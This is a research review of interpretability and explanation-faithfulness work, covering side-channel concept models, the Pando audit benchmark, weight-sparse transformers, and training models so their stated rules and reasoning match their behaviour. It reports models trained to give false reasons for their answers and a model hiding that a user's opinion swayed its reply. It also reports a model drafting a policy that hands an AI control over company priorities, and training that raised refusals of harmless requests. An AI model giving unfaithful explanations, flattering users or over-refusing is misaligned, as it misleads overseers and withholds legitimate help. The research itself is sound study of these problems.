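Some network designs have the prescribed variables built in. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people understand, such as whether a picture shows whiskers or a tail, then uses only those concepts to predict whether it shows a cat. The bank could build a network that first estimates whether an applicant can afford the repayments and whether they pay on time, then uses only those two estimates to approve or reject the application.

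A short list of concepts rarely contains everything needed for an accurate prediction, so many designs add a side channel, a set of unlabelled numbers that go straight from the input to the final decision. The bank's network could then assess affordability and punctuality correctly for every applicant but base its decision on something else, such as postcode, and an auditor who checked only the two concepts would not notice.

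Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure this by running the network twice, once normally and once with the side channel carrying the same information for every input, such as its average over the training data. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which both runs give the same answer. The score has some sampling error. For a score of 60% on 1,000 inputs, Debot and Marra report a 95% interval of 58% to 62%, but their formula gives about 56% to 64%.

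They also use the difference between the two runs as a training penalty:

task error + α × concept error + β × divergence between the two runs.

A larger β makes the network rely less on the side channel. Without this penalty, the networks relied on it heavily, even when the concepts were sufficient and the final step was flexible enough to use them.

The loss in accuracy varied a great deal. On photographs of celebrities, a network with a linear final step was 84.94% accurate without the penalty and 84.75% with it. The penalty also made the final step easier to interpret. Without it, many of the largest weights for predicting whether a person was young were on unlabelled side-channel numbers, whereas with it the large weights were on concepts such as grey hair.

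On a second task, adding two handwritten digits, networks trained with the penalty and a linear final step were either accurate but completely dependent on the side channel, or independent of it but very inaccurate. The concepts identify both digits and so contain enough information to compute the sum, but these final steps could not combine them in the right way.

Debot and Marra show the same problem in a simpler case, where the answer is "yes" if exactly one of two concepts is true. No weighted sum of the two concepts can separate "yes" from "no", but the side channel can carry "first but not second" and "second but not first", whose sum gives the right answer. A more flexible final step solves this without a side channel, but if that step is a neural network, people can no longer read how it combines the concepts.

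Earlier methods encouraged networks to use their concepts more, which is a weaker requirement. If an expert corrects a mistaken concept and the decision improves, the network clearly uses that concept, but it may also get a lot of information from the side channel. Ordinary interchange intervention training has the same weakness. The side-channel penalty serves a similar purpose to the strictness error.

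### Pando: can auditors find a rule that training put there?

Researchers can also use networks trained to follow a known rule to test whether interpretability tools help an auditor. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to answer yes-or-no questions about buying a car, choosing a film or violating a safety policy according to hidden decision trees. Each input had ten named fields, such as price or colour, and the tree used between one and four of them. The researchers trained each model on 100,000 examples and kept only models that agreed with their tree on more than 95% of new examples.

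A third of the models also learned to state the true reasons for each answer, a third learned no explanations, and the rest learned to confidently give false reasons based on fields that the tree never used. This design addresses a problem with earlier tests of interpretability tools. If an auditor can get the rule just by asking the model, a tool may seem useful when it only helps the auditor ask better questions.

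The researchers express this as a limit on what a tool can add. For an ideal auditor,

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2),

where I is the information that the tool's output gives about the model's answer beyond what the examples and the explanation already provide. If the explanation reveals the whole rule, I is zero and no tool can help. A gain of five percentage points requires I to be at least 0.005 (in natural units, or about 0.007 bits).

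Each auditor saw ten inputs with the model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool on those inputs. The auditors were themselves language models. GPT-5.1 wrote down a rule, and GPT-4.1 applied it to 90 further inputs. The table shows how often the resulting predictions matched the model's answers:

| Help in addition to the ten examples | No explanations | True explanations | False explanations |
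|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model worked best when its explanations were true, but lowered accuracy when they were false. In the other two groups, the gradient methods added roughly three to five points. These methods estimate how strongly each field influences the choice between yes and no; relevance patching is a refined version of them. None of the remaining tools improved on the ten examples alone by more than half a point. They included the logit lens, which converts activations in the middle layers into scores for possible next words, and circuit tracing with transcoders, the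 method behind attribution graphs. The transcoders and autoencoders may have been at a disadvantage because they came from a public collection made for Gemma 2 before this fine-tuning.

To find out why gradients helped, Zhong and colleagues examined the importance scores each tool gave to five of the fields in the car models. Whether a field belonged to the hidden rule explained an extra 56% of the variation in scores for relevance patching, compared with 19% for plain gradients and at most 2% for the other tools tested. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which field was being scored, so one field would score higher than another whether or not either affected the decision.

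Gradients were better at showing which fields mattered than at revealing the full rule. For models without explanations, relevance patching raised an auditor's score for naming the correct fields and avoiding wrong ones from 61.6 to 78.4. But a tree that uses four fields has 15 questions, many with their own numerical cutoffs, and ten examples aren't enough to determine them all. For these trees, accuracy rose only from 57.2% to 60.8%, and guessing would get about half right. With three examples instead of ten, relevance patching helped more, adding about ten points.

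A simple baseline program scored close to the gradient methods without access to the model's internals. It assumed that the rule was a decision tree and took a majority vote among trees that fitted the ten examples. It scored 77.1% for models without explanations and 78.5% for models with false ones. Correctly assuming the form of the rule therefore helped about as much as looking inside the model.

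The researchers also asked Claude Code, an AI coding agent, to improve the auditor. It tried 78 variants over about 25 hours and gained another one or two points over relevance patching. It found no new source of information in the models, though it tried attention weights and hidden activations, among other things.

This setting was easy in some ways, since the fields had names and the rules were short. A real audit might involve features that no field describes, but it might also let the auditor choose which inputs to try instead of relying on ten random examples.

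Zhong and colleagues do not claim that the fine-tuned models contain decision trees. Training rewarded only correct answers, and a network can produce a tree's answers without checking the tree's conditions in order, or at all. Pando therefore tests whether a tool helps predict what a model will do. It can't show whether circuit tracing described the models' internal steps correctly, because nobody knows what those steps were.

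## Training a network to have small circuits

The training methods described so far all start from a rule, causal model or list of concepts, so they only work if someone already knows what the network should compute. Nobody has such a rule for most of what a language model does. Another option is to let the network learn its own procedure, but give it so few connections that the procedure should be simple enough to read.

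In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers to have small circuits by making almost all of their weights zero. In an ordinary ("dense") transformer, each MLP unit reads from and writes to thousands of channels, the numbers that make up the residual stream. A concept can be spread over many channels, and one channel can serve many concepts. If a unit has only a few connections, spreading a concept out uses up connections that the network needs elsewhere, so training favours keeping the concept in one place.

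### Keeping one weight in a thousand

The networks have roughly the same design as GPT-2 and were trained to predict Python code. Each training step adjusts the weights in the usual way, then keeps the weights furthest from zero in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. Every weight can be nonzero at the start, and the share allowed to be nonzero falls steadily over the first half of training. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again, because training continues to calculate how it should change.

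In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The same limit would leave the toy loan network with 12 of its 12,100 weights, too few to connect its 200 inner units. Sparse networks therefore must be much wider than dense ones with the same number of nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues also limited the activations, allowing about a quarter to be nonzero at a time. They made one exception to sparsity, a full table of how likely each token is to follow the one before it. The table is easy to interpret, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs.

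### Finding the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. In one, the network has to close a string with the same quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, and continue with `.add` for a set or `+=` for a string.

To find the circuit for a task, they used adjustable gates like those that shortened the D-RASP programs, but placed them on nodes instead of connections. A node is a single MLP unit, a single channel inside an attention head, or the point where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A closed gate fixes its node's activation at the average over the training text. They searched for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability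 of about 86% for the right token.

The researchers compared a sparse and a dense network that predicted Python code equally well. At any given task loss, the sparse network's circuits had on average about 16 times fewer edges than the dense network's. The circuits were also necessary for the tasks, since removing only their nodes from the full network severely damaged its performance.

### Closing a quotation

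The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP layer, one unit detects opening quotation marks of either kind. A second unit is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first unit's output to decide where to attend and the second's to decide what to copy. At the end of the string, the head attends to the opening mark and fetches its type, and the network predicts the matching closing mark.

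The circuit's two units and two attention channels have only 41 edges connecting them to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could find this circuit by following edges, without choosing a task first. They also checked what the nodes respond to across the whole range of training text. Some nodes had exactly the same meaning there as in the task, but others did not.

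### A circuit that predicts its own mistakes

The second circuit determines whether a list should end with `]` or, if it is nested inside another list, with `]]`. An attention channel detects opening brackets, and its head averages this signal over all the tokens so far. This average measures nesting depth. A second head produces `]]` only if the average exceeds a threshold.

Because an average depends on the length of the text, this circuit should make predictable mistakes. Suppose the threshold is 0.15:

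| Text so far | Tokens | Opening brackets | Average | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | `]` (right) |
| Nested list | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | `]]` (right) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | `]]` (wrong) |
| Long nested list | 40 | 2 | 0.05 | `]` (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues tested the network on both kinds of text, and it made both mistakes. The full network also failed on long lists before pruning, as did dense networks of similar ability. The bracket-checking program that Huang and colleagues decompiled also works with shares, but it corrects for the length of the text, which this circuit does not do. The program compares the shares with that of the start marker, which shrinks at the same rate as they do when the text grows.

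The successful prediction is better evidence for the circuit than its small size is, because the search for the circuit never used long lists. However, the description is incomplete. Gao and colleagues removed a layer that seemed only to amplify the depth signal, and rescaled the signal to compensate. The six channels in the circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts omitted from the description have another 1,217, so this circuit would be hard to find without a task to guide the search.

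They interpreted only one other circuit by hand, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. They chose all three for looking simple, and each took a researcher about a day. They also acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing. In early experiments, replacing the nodes outside a circuit with values from other inputs was a much harder test than replacing them with their averages.

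### What sparsity costs

For a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improves both. However, Gao and colleagues have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

Sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense networks of similar ability, both to train and to run. AI chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks but about 60 trillion on anything else, and sparse networks can't make good use of the faster hardware because their nonzero weights are scattered. Better software would narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues don't expect it to close, so they think sparse networks are unlikely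 ever to match the most capable models. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls having to train a new network a downside of the approach, but the team accepts it because the circuits are so clean.

### Bridges to an existing network

A sparse network would be more useful if it could explain a dense one that people already use. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse network alongside a fixed dense network, with a bridge before each attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that translates the dense network's activations into the sparse network's, and a decoder that translates in the other direction. This makes the method a form of extraction, as this report uses the term.

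Besides ordinary training on Python code, the sparse network and the bridges learn from three kinds of error:

- the difference between the translated activations and the real ones, in both directions;
- the KL divergence from the dense network's output when a run starts in the dense network and finishes in the sparse one;
- the same divergence when a run starts in the sparse network and finishes in the dense one.

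Ideally, every mixture of the two networks would give the right output. A four-layer network has four attention parts and four MLP parts, which allows 2⁸ = 256 mixtures, so training uses only runs that switch between the networks once.

In a first test, the researchers gave both networks a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They found the sparse network's channel for the type of mark, calculated the change that would make it indicate a single mark, and used a bridge to apply the corresponding change to the dense network. The dense network's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. In a second test, they changed a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon. The effect was similar but weaker. These results, which Gao and colleagues call preliminary, suggest that the dense network represents the same information, but not that it uses the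 same circuit to process that information.

### Does pruning find circuits that the network doesn't use?

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (February 2026) repeated the main experiment with two-layer networks trained on simple stories. The tasks were to choose "he" or "she" after a name, choose "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and decide whether a sentence should end in a question mark. Sparse networks usually had smaller circuits than a dense one, though the advantage was less consistent on the question mark task. The circuits also looked easy to interpret, but Drori found four signs that they didn't describe what the networks were doing.

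Pruning could find a circuit even for a nonsense task. Drori changed the pronoun task so that the correct continuation was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". There is no reason to expect a network trained on stories to contain a circuit for this task, but pruning found one of about 30 nodes that got more than 95% of the examples right. The real task took about 10 nodes, so the size of a circuit carries some information.

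A pruned circuit can also leave out an important step. The original network chooses a pronoun by attending strongly to the name. One pruned circuit instead attends equally to every token, and it still works because its remaining nodes are active almost only on names.

A node's role in a circuit could also differ from its role in the original network. In one circuit for question marks, a node distinguishes questions from other sentences, but in the original network, its activation at the end of a sentence doesn't indicate whether the sentence is a question.

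Finally, circuits could follow a different rule from the network. The two-name task has sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name. In the sentences Drori used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. If Samuel replaces Mia, the first rule still gives "him" but the second gives "her". The original network got 81% of such same-gender sentences right, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points. Of the 77 runs that reached the required loss, many produced circuits that used only the second rule.

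The division step in layer normalisation may partly explain this. Suppose the original network adds 10 towards the right answer in a stream of size 50, which becomes 0.2 after the division. A pruned circuit might add only 1, but if removing the other nodes shrinks the stream to size 2, the result is 0.5. The circuit then appears to do everything the original network did, though it adds only a tenth as much. Fixing the divisor at its original value made the circuits much larger. On same-gender sentences, it also brought the circuits' answers closer to those of the full network in one model, but moved them further away in a smaller model.

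### How far does the criticism reach?

Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed and that the results are little evidence about whether sparse training is promising. The results also don't apply directly to Gao and colleagues' circuits, because Drori fixed removed nodes at zero instead of at their averages. Using zero gave smaller circuits in most cases, though a reader who replied to the post had generally found the opposite. Drori thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, but then even the pronoun task would have needed about 100 nodes.

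The bracket circuit holds up fairly well against this criticism, because it correctly predicted mistakes that the unpruned network makes on new kinds of text. The 16-fold difference is more vulnerable to it, because it is an average over 20 tasks and the researchers interpreted only a few of the circuits by hand. Drori suggests repeating the comparison with a better pruning method to see if the difference remains.

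Another reader, who works on parameter decomposition, proposed removing either a random selection of the nodes outside the circuit or the selection that does the most damage, as VPD does with pieces of weights. This would make it harder for pruning to remove important nodes whose effects happen to cancel. The reader added that the search for the most damaging selection needs limits, such as using the same selection for a whole batch of inputs, because otherwise it can break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise in particular inputs.

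Comparisons between circuits also depend on the method used. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse networks to predict the next step of short logical proofs, then tested whether the two kinds share a circuit. The overlap was high when they compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads. But many heads had equal scores, and the overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke these ties at random instead of by a fixed rule. The overlap in connections was low and sometimes close to chance.

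### Sparser weights, but not simpler decisions

Engineers can set most of a trained network's weights to zero with little loss of accuracy. If this alone made the network easier to understand, compute-intensive sparse training would be unnecessary. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, tested whether it does, using a transformer that classifies images. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of its weights and then retrained it to recover accuracy.

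Zhang looked for the nodes behind the network's decisions about each of 100 classes, such as "American alligator", and took several precautions against the problems Drori had found. Each circuit had to reproduce the network's own decisions, including its mistakes. Zhang limited layer normalisation so that it could not amplify the remaining nodes more than it would in the full network. Zhang also trimmed the circuits so that all versions of the network were compared at the same level of agreement.

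| Version of the network | Modularity of the weights | Circuit size, share of all nodes | Share of nonzero weights in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.27 | 15.0% | 22.8% |
| 70% of weights removed | 0.54 | 15.8% | 24.2% |
| 90% of weights removed | 1.03 | 15.8% | 24.9% |

Modularity measures how cleanly the weights divide into separate groups, compared with the same weights in shuffled positions. It rose greatly, but the circuits became slightly larger, using more than 11,000 of the network's 74,160 nodes. They contained about a third and a ninth as many weights, but only because the networks had fewer weights throughout. Without the limit on layer normalisation, the pruned networks' circuits could look smaller than the original network's.

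The network's accuracy on a class generally depended more on the weights in that class's circuit than on other weights. When Zhang removed 70% of the weights without retraining, accuracy on alligators fell from 92% to 48%. Restoring only the missing weights inside the alligator circuit brought it back to 92%. Across all classes, restoring weights inside a class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage under one pruning method, while restoring as many weights elsewhere undid at most 42%.

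This result doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, because Zhang's network had organised its computation before it lost any weights. Zhang suggests that a sparsity limit can shape how a network computes if it applies during training, but not if the network is pruned afterwards. Zhang hasn't tested this by training the same network with sparse weights from the start. The study does give a reason to question the 16-fold figure, which counts edges. A sparse network has fewer edges per node, so its circuits could have fewer edges without having fewer nodes. Drori counted nodes in a replication and found that the sparse networks' circuits were still usually smaller, which suggests that having fewer edges per node isn't the whole explanation.

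### Explaining one weight at a time

Researchers can also study sparse networks without pruning them for a task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed single weights from the MLP layers and recorded where in ordinary text the network's predictions changed most. They showed these passages to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short Python functions meant to describe when the weight matters.

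To test a description of when a weight matters, the researchers kept the weight only where the description applied, then only where it didn't. A good description recovers at least 75% of the performance lost by removing the weight in the first test, and at most 25% in the second. It must also apply to no more than half of the text, because otherwise "everywhere" would pass. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' network, the description "the current token is `import` or `from`" passed almost perfectly.

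The table shows the share of nonzero weights with a successful description. The strictest test required reliable success across ten new samples of text:

| Network | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse network | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse network | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense network | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

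The fairest comparison is between Drori's two networks, which were trained on the same stories. The sparse one did better on every test, most clearly on the strictest. Changing the language model that wrote the descriptions changed the percentages, by up to 30 points on the less strict tests, but not the order of the networks. Even in the best network, 85% of the nonzero weights had no description that passed the strictest test.

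Single weights can also be more specific than the units they belong to. One unit in Gao and colleagues' network responds mainly to numbers, and its nine input weights include separate ones for numbers with one, two and three digits. But the descriptions cover only when a weight matters, not what it computes. They rarely refer to anything beyond two or three neighbouring tokens, and none mentions whether the text is inside an open string. The quotation circuit tracks this by combining several weights.

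## Aligning a language model's stated rules with its behaviour

A language model can also provide a simplified model of itself by describing its behaviour in words. When asked how it handles requests for personal data, it might answer that it explains privacy law but never helps anyone find a stranger's address. Such a rule is easy to read and can be obtained without searching the network for a circuit. But ordinary training scores each answer separately, so a model can learn to give plausible descriptions of its behaviour whether or not they are true.

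Some stated rules are definite enough that a single response can prove them false. For example, when asked about its defaults and exceptions in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.1 stated that it refuses every request for content depicting sexual violence, however the user frames it. Most rules are vaguer, so researchers need a way to measure how informative a rule is about the model's behaviour.

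### Measuring how well an explanation predicts

Simulatability is how well someone given an explanation can predict what a model will do. Suppose a loan officer sees that the bank's network refused one applicant and has to guess its decision on a similar one. The officer is right 70% of the time without an explanation and 94% of the time after reading the network's explanation of the first decision. The explanation therefore closes 24 of the 30 points between the officer's original accuracy and perfect accuracy, or 0.8 of the gap.

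Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call this share the normalised simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The score is 1 if the explanation makes every prediction correct, 0 if it doesn't help, and negative if it misleads. The score becomes unstable when people already predict well without the explanation. A fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% gives a score of −1, but a fall from 50% to 40% gives only −0.2.

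The result also depends on which new cases the predictor has to judge. Mayne and colleagues repeat an example in which a model's explanation of why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea compares their weights. That explanation isn't enough to predict the model's answer to whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, because it doesn't include the model's estimate of the bill's weight. The researchers therefore paired real records that differed in at most two features, such as two heart patients of different ages.

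The researchers tested 18 language models on 7,000 such pairs, with five language models as predictors, including some of the 18. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with gains of 0.11 to 0.37, or about 4 to 11 percentage points. Explanations written by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. But for 5% to 15% of explanations, all five predictors were wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, and explained that with equal numbers it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the two groups, it swerved, again killing the men.

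### Changing the rule or changing the conduct

Pres and colleagues turn this kind of prediction into a training objective. In their method, Self-CTRL, a model answers a general question q, such as how it handles requests that involve discrimination, by writing a rule e. It also writes a response y to a particular request x of that kind. The model writes the rule and the response each without seeing the other. A consistency score φ(e, y) is high if the two fit together.

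There are two ways to raise the score, and each has its own loss:

L(behaviour) = −average of φ(e, y) × log p(y | x)

L(explanation) = −average of φ(e, y) × log p(e | q)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to an output, and the average runs over rules and responses sampled from the model. Reducing the first loss makes responses that fit the rule more likely. Reducing the second makes rules that fit the responses more likely. The full objective mixes them:

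L = λ L(behaviour) + (1 − λ) L(explanation)

With λ = 0, training changes only the model's explanations, which is another way of extracting a rule from the model. With λ = 1, training changes only the behaviour, so the model is trained to follow its stated rule. With λ = 0.5, training changes both.

In explanation training, the model writes several candidate rules, and each is scored against the model's most probable response to the request. Training makes the rules with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. Behaviour training does the same with candidate responses, scoring each against the model's most probable rule.

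### Reporting the bias of a coin

Pres and colleagues first tried explanation training on a task where they could calculate consistency exactly. They taught Llama 3.1 8B to imitate 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.9. They also taught it to write a short program stating the probability for 50 of the coins, while for the other 50 they trained it only on sequences of flips.

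The score for a stated probability p is the average log-likelihood of the model's own flips. If h of them are heads and t are tails, it is

φ = (h log p + t log(1 − p)) / (h + t).

If the model flips 70 heads and 30 tails, stating a 0.7 probability of heads scores −0.61, stating 0.5 scores −0.69 and stating 0.9 scores −0.76. The model therefore scores highest by stating its actual probability of heads, and nobody has to tell it that probability.

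The researchers trained the model on 40 of the coins it knew only from flips and kept the remaining ten for testing. They scored its stated probabilities by R², which is 1 when they match the model's flips exactly and 0 when they do no better than always giving the average. R² rose from −0.23 to 0.65 on the 40 training coins and from 0.24 to 0.64 on the ten test coins. A model that had learned the true probabilities of all 90 other coins reached 0.62 on the same test. Ten coins are a small sample, but the result suggests that a model can learn to report a regularity in its own outputs without being given the right answer.

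### Rules about refusing requests

In the second experiment, the same language model had to describe when it refuses requests. The researchers sorted requests into ten categories, such as privacy and hate speech, and trained on 756 requests from eight of them. For each category, the model wrote two or three sentences about what it would not generate, what it would generate, and under which conditions.

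No formula can determine whether a response follows such a rule, so copies of the original model acted as a jury. To test the rules, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 400 requests close to the boundary between harmless and harmful. It then predicted whether the trained model would refuse each one, with and without reading the rule. The last column of the table follows from the other two:

| Training | Accuracy without the rule | Normalised gain | Accuracy with the rule |
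|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | −0.09 | about 71% |
| Explanation training | 73.2% | 0.81 | about 95% |
| Behaviour training | 78.5% | −0.29 | about 72% |

Before training, the rules were slightly worse than useless. Explanation training made them highly informative, but they remained misleading after behaviour training. Behaviour training did reduce the share of harmful requests that succeeded on HarmBench, a standard set of such requests, from 15% to 0.5%, but it raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%. Mixed training gave intermediate results, with a gain of 0.66, 3.5% of harmful requests succeeding and 7% of harmless ones refused.

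Pres and colleagues attribute the low gain after behaviour training partly to how it was measured. The untrained rules were vague, so training the model to satisfy them pushed it towards general caution, which Gemini could predict without reading any rule. This explains why the rules added little, but not why reading them lowered Gemini's accuracy by about six points. They also suggest that the model may have learned to follow its rules on the training requests but not on new ones.

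The stated rule may not have been needed to improve behaviour. For comparison, the researchers trained a copy to give responses that it would endorse, without showing the judge any rule. This copy did slightly better than the one trained to follow its rules in a test where Gemini read a rule and wrote requests that the model should refuse or answer.

On the same test, the model at first refused only 36% of the requests that its rules implied it should refuse. After explanation training, this figure was 92%. The training was designed to keep the model's behaviour the same, and the figure rose because the rules changed to cover requests that the model already refused.

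In one case, a user asked for a policy giving an AI assistant ultimate control over a company's product priorities. The model wrote the policy both before and after explanation training. After that training, its new rule for requests about AI identity and human control mentioned hacking credit card systems, suicide methods and physical harm. The rule was consistent with the response because it no longer prohibited anything relevant to the request. After behaviour or mixed training, the model refused.

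A more accurate rule can therefore require much less of the model. Such a rule is useful to an auditor, who learns that the model will hand over authority when asked. It would be a poor result for a developer who wanted the original rule to hold, because weakening the stated rule to match the behaviour improves the consistency score just as much as changing the behaviour to match the rule.

### Why models start saying "be safe"

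The objective has trivial solutions. For example, a model that says it refuses everything, and does, is perfectly consistent. Pres and colleagues also found that models often drifted towards the same principle for every kind of request, such as "be safe". Almost any response can count as safe under some interpretation, so this principle scores well but doesn't help predict what the model will do.

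They made several changes to prevent this:

- They replaced dozens of overlapping principles with the ten categories, and asked for concrete conditions instead of a general principle.
- They gave the eight jurors conflicting moral outlooks. One favours whatever maximises well-being, for example, and another rejects that approach. A vague rule should divide such a jury, while a precise one should not.
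- They added a reward for engaging with requests that the stated rule doesn't require the model to refuse.
- They continued ordinary training on general instructions whenever behaviour could change. When only one side was meant to change, they penalised drift on the other.

Ideally, each juror would use the rule to predict the response, just as the stated probability predicts a coin's flips. In practice, the small models serving as jurors made predictions that varied too little to be useful, and it was hard to stop them from judging whether a response was good. The researchers therefore asked them only whether the response complied with the rule, and they call this loss of real prediction the biggest limitation of their approach. One consequence is that all eight jurors accepted the rule about credit cards for the request about product priorities, despite instructions to reject irrelevant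 rules.

The training requests also have to include both requests that a rule permits and requests that it forbids. When the researchers applied the method to Qwen3-8B, a model that complied with almost everything, vague and specific rules fitted its behaviour equally well. Consistency rose, but the rules became only slightly better at predicting refusals.

Mixed training is also difficult because the model's behaviour changes while the model is learning to describe it. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) studied this with Qwen3-8B by producing new target explanations at every training step and controlling what share were true of the model at that step. When at least 70% were true, the model's explanations matched its current behaviour better than its original behaviour. When 60% or fewer were true, its explanations matched neither.

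### Training a model to admit what influenced it

Many language models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read this chain of thought for signs of trouble. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward reasoning that helps a simulator, another language model, predict the answer to a related question. Whereas Self-CTRL asks for a rule covering a whole category, this method works on one answer at a time:

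1. Add a cue to a question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one of the answers.
2. Run the model on the question with and without the cue.
3. Show the simulator the version with the cue, along with the model's reasoning and answer, and ask what the model would answer without the cue.
4. If the simulator is wrong, have the model rewrite its reasoning, for up to ten attempts, until the simulator gets it right.
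5. Train the model to make the successful reasoning more likely and the unsuccessful reasoning less likely.

For successful reasoning r⁺ and unsuccessful reasoning r⁻, each taken together with its answer, the loss is

−R log p(r⁺) − 0.4 R log(1 − p(r⁻)),

where R depends on whether the reasoning helps or harms the simulator compared with seeing the answer alone.

The method doesn't try to stop the model from deferring to the professor. In one example, a user said she had eaten a donut her husband was saving for the morning, and that she thought this was acceptable. The model agreed with her before and after training. Before training, it reasoned that the matter was minor and gave no sign that her opinion had affected its answer. After training, it reasoned that eating the donut was wrong, then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

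A model could learn to write such sentences whether or not they were true, so Hase and Potts also measured false alarms. On one set of logic questions, the share of influential cues the simulator detected rose from 12% to 87%, while false alarms stayed below 3%. Across four datasets, a score combining detections and false alarms rose by 31 to 48 points. The improvement carried over to cues the model had not seen in training. Instructing a model to explain itself faithfully worked much less well.

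Training raised the simulator's accuracy by only about two points on more varied questions, such as those asking for the least instead of the most. On two of the four datasets, this gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from better reasoning. Training also helped little with cues against an answer, raising the combined score only from 53 to 57, compared with a rise from 34 to 72 for cues in favour of one. Training on cues didn't help with the varied questions, or vice versa, so models seem to learn to report a particular kind of influence rather than to explain themselves in general.

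### When better explanations mislead better readers

Planted cues are an easy case, because the researchers know in advance what might have influenced the answer. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for surprising behaviour in response to ordinary prompts. An AI agent then edited each prompt in several ways to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a small function for generating random numbers in 26 of 30 responses. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but it didn't use them as limits. Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the errors to 1 in 30.

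The researchers used thousands of such investigations to train models to explain their own behaviour. To test the explanations, they had five simulators of different strengths predict whether a given edit would change the model's behaviour. Explanations from the untrained models did not affect the simulators' accuracy. Those from the trained models helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones less accurate. The trained models had learned to name specific causes and edits with confidence, but they were often wrong. A strong simulator could already predict well from the conversation alone, so relying on these explanations could reduce its accuracy more.

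In another test, users described a personal conflict and said who they thought was at fault. A copy of Qwen3-8B trained to write explanations could barely tell when the user's opinion had changed its answer. It cited the opinion as a cause in 84% of cases where it had changed the answer and 82% of cases where it had not. A second copy, trained only to answer yes or no about whether a given edit had an effect, recognised 82% of the real effects with 9% false alarms. Answering a direct question about one possible cause was evidently easier than finding the cause unprompted. A much larger model did better at writing explanations, citing the user's opinion in 61% of cases where it had changed the answer and 31% where it had not.

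Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because they studied unusual mistakes in long conversations, while Mayne and colleagues studied decisions about short, structured records. The two studies also differ on whether models have special knowledge of themselves. Mayne and colleagues took the advantage of self-explanations over other models' explanations as evidence that they do. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on the same data about one of them, and that model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other did.

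Tools that read a model's activations didn't help either. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted the effects of prompt edits with an AUC of 0.814 from the conversation alone, and 0.808 to 0.812 when it was also given one of three tools, including a natural language autoencoder. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them.

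### Simulators that ignore the explanation

A bad explanation can mislead a strong simulator, but a weaker simulator may barely respond to any explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) used language models as simulators of text classifiers, such as one that identifies a person's occupation from a biography. Each simulator received some of a classifier's decisions, with explanations, and then predicted its decisions on new texts.

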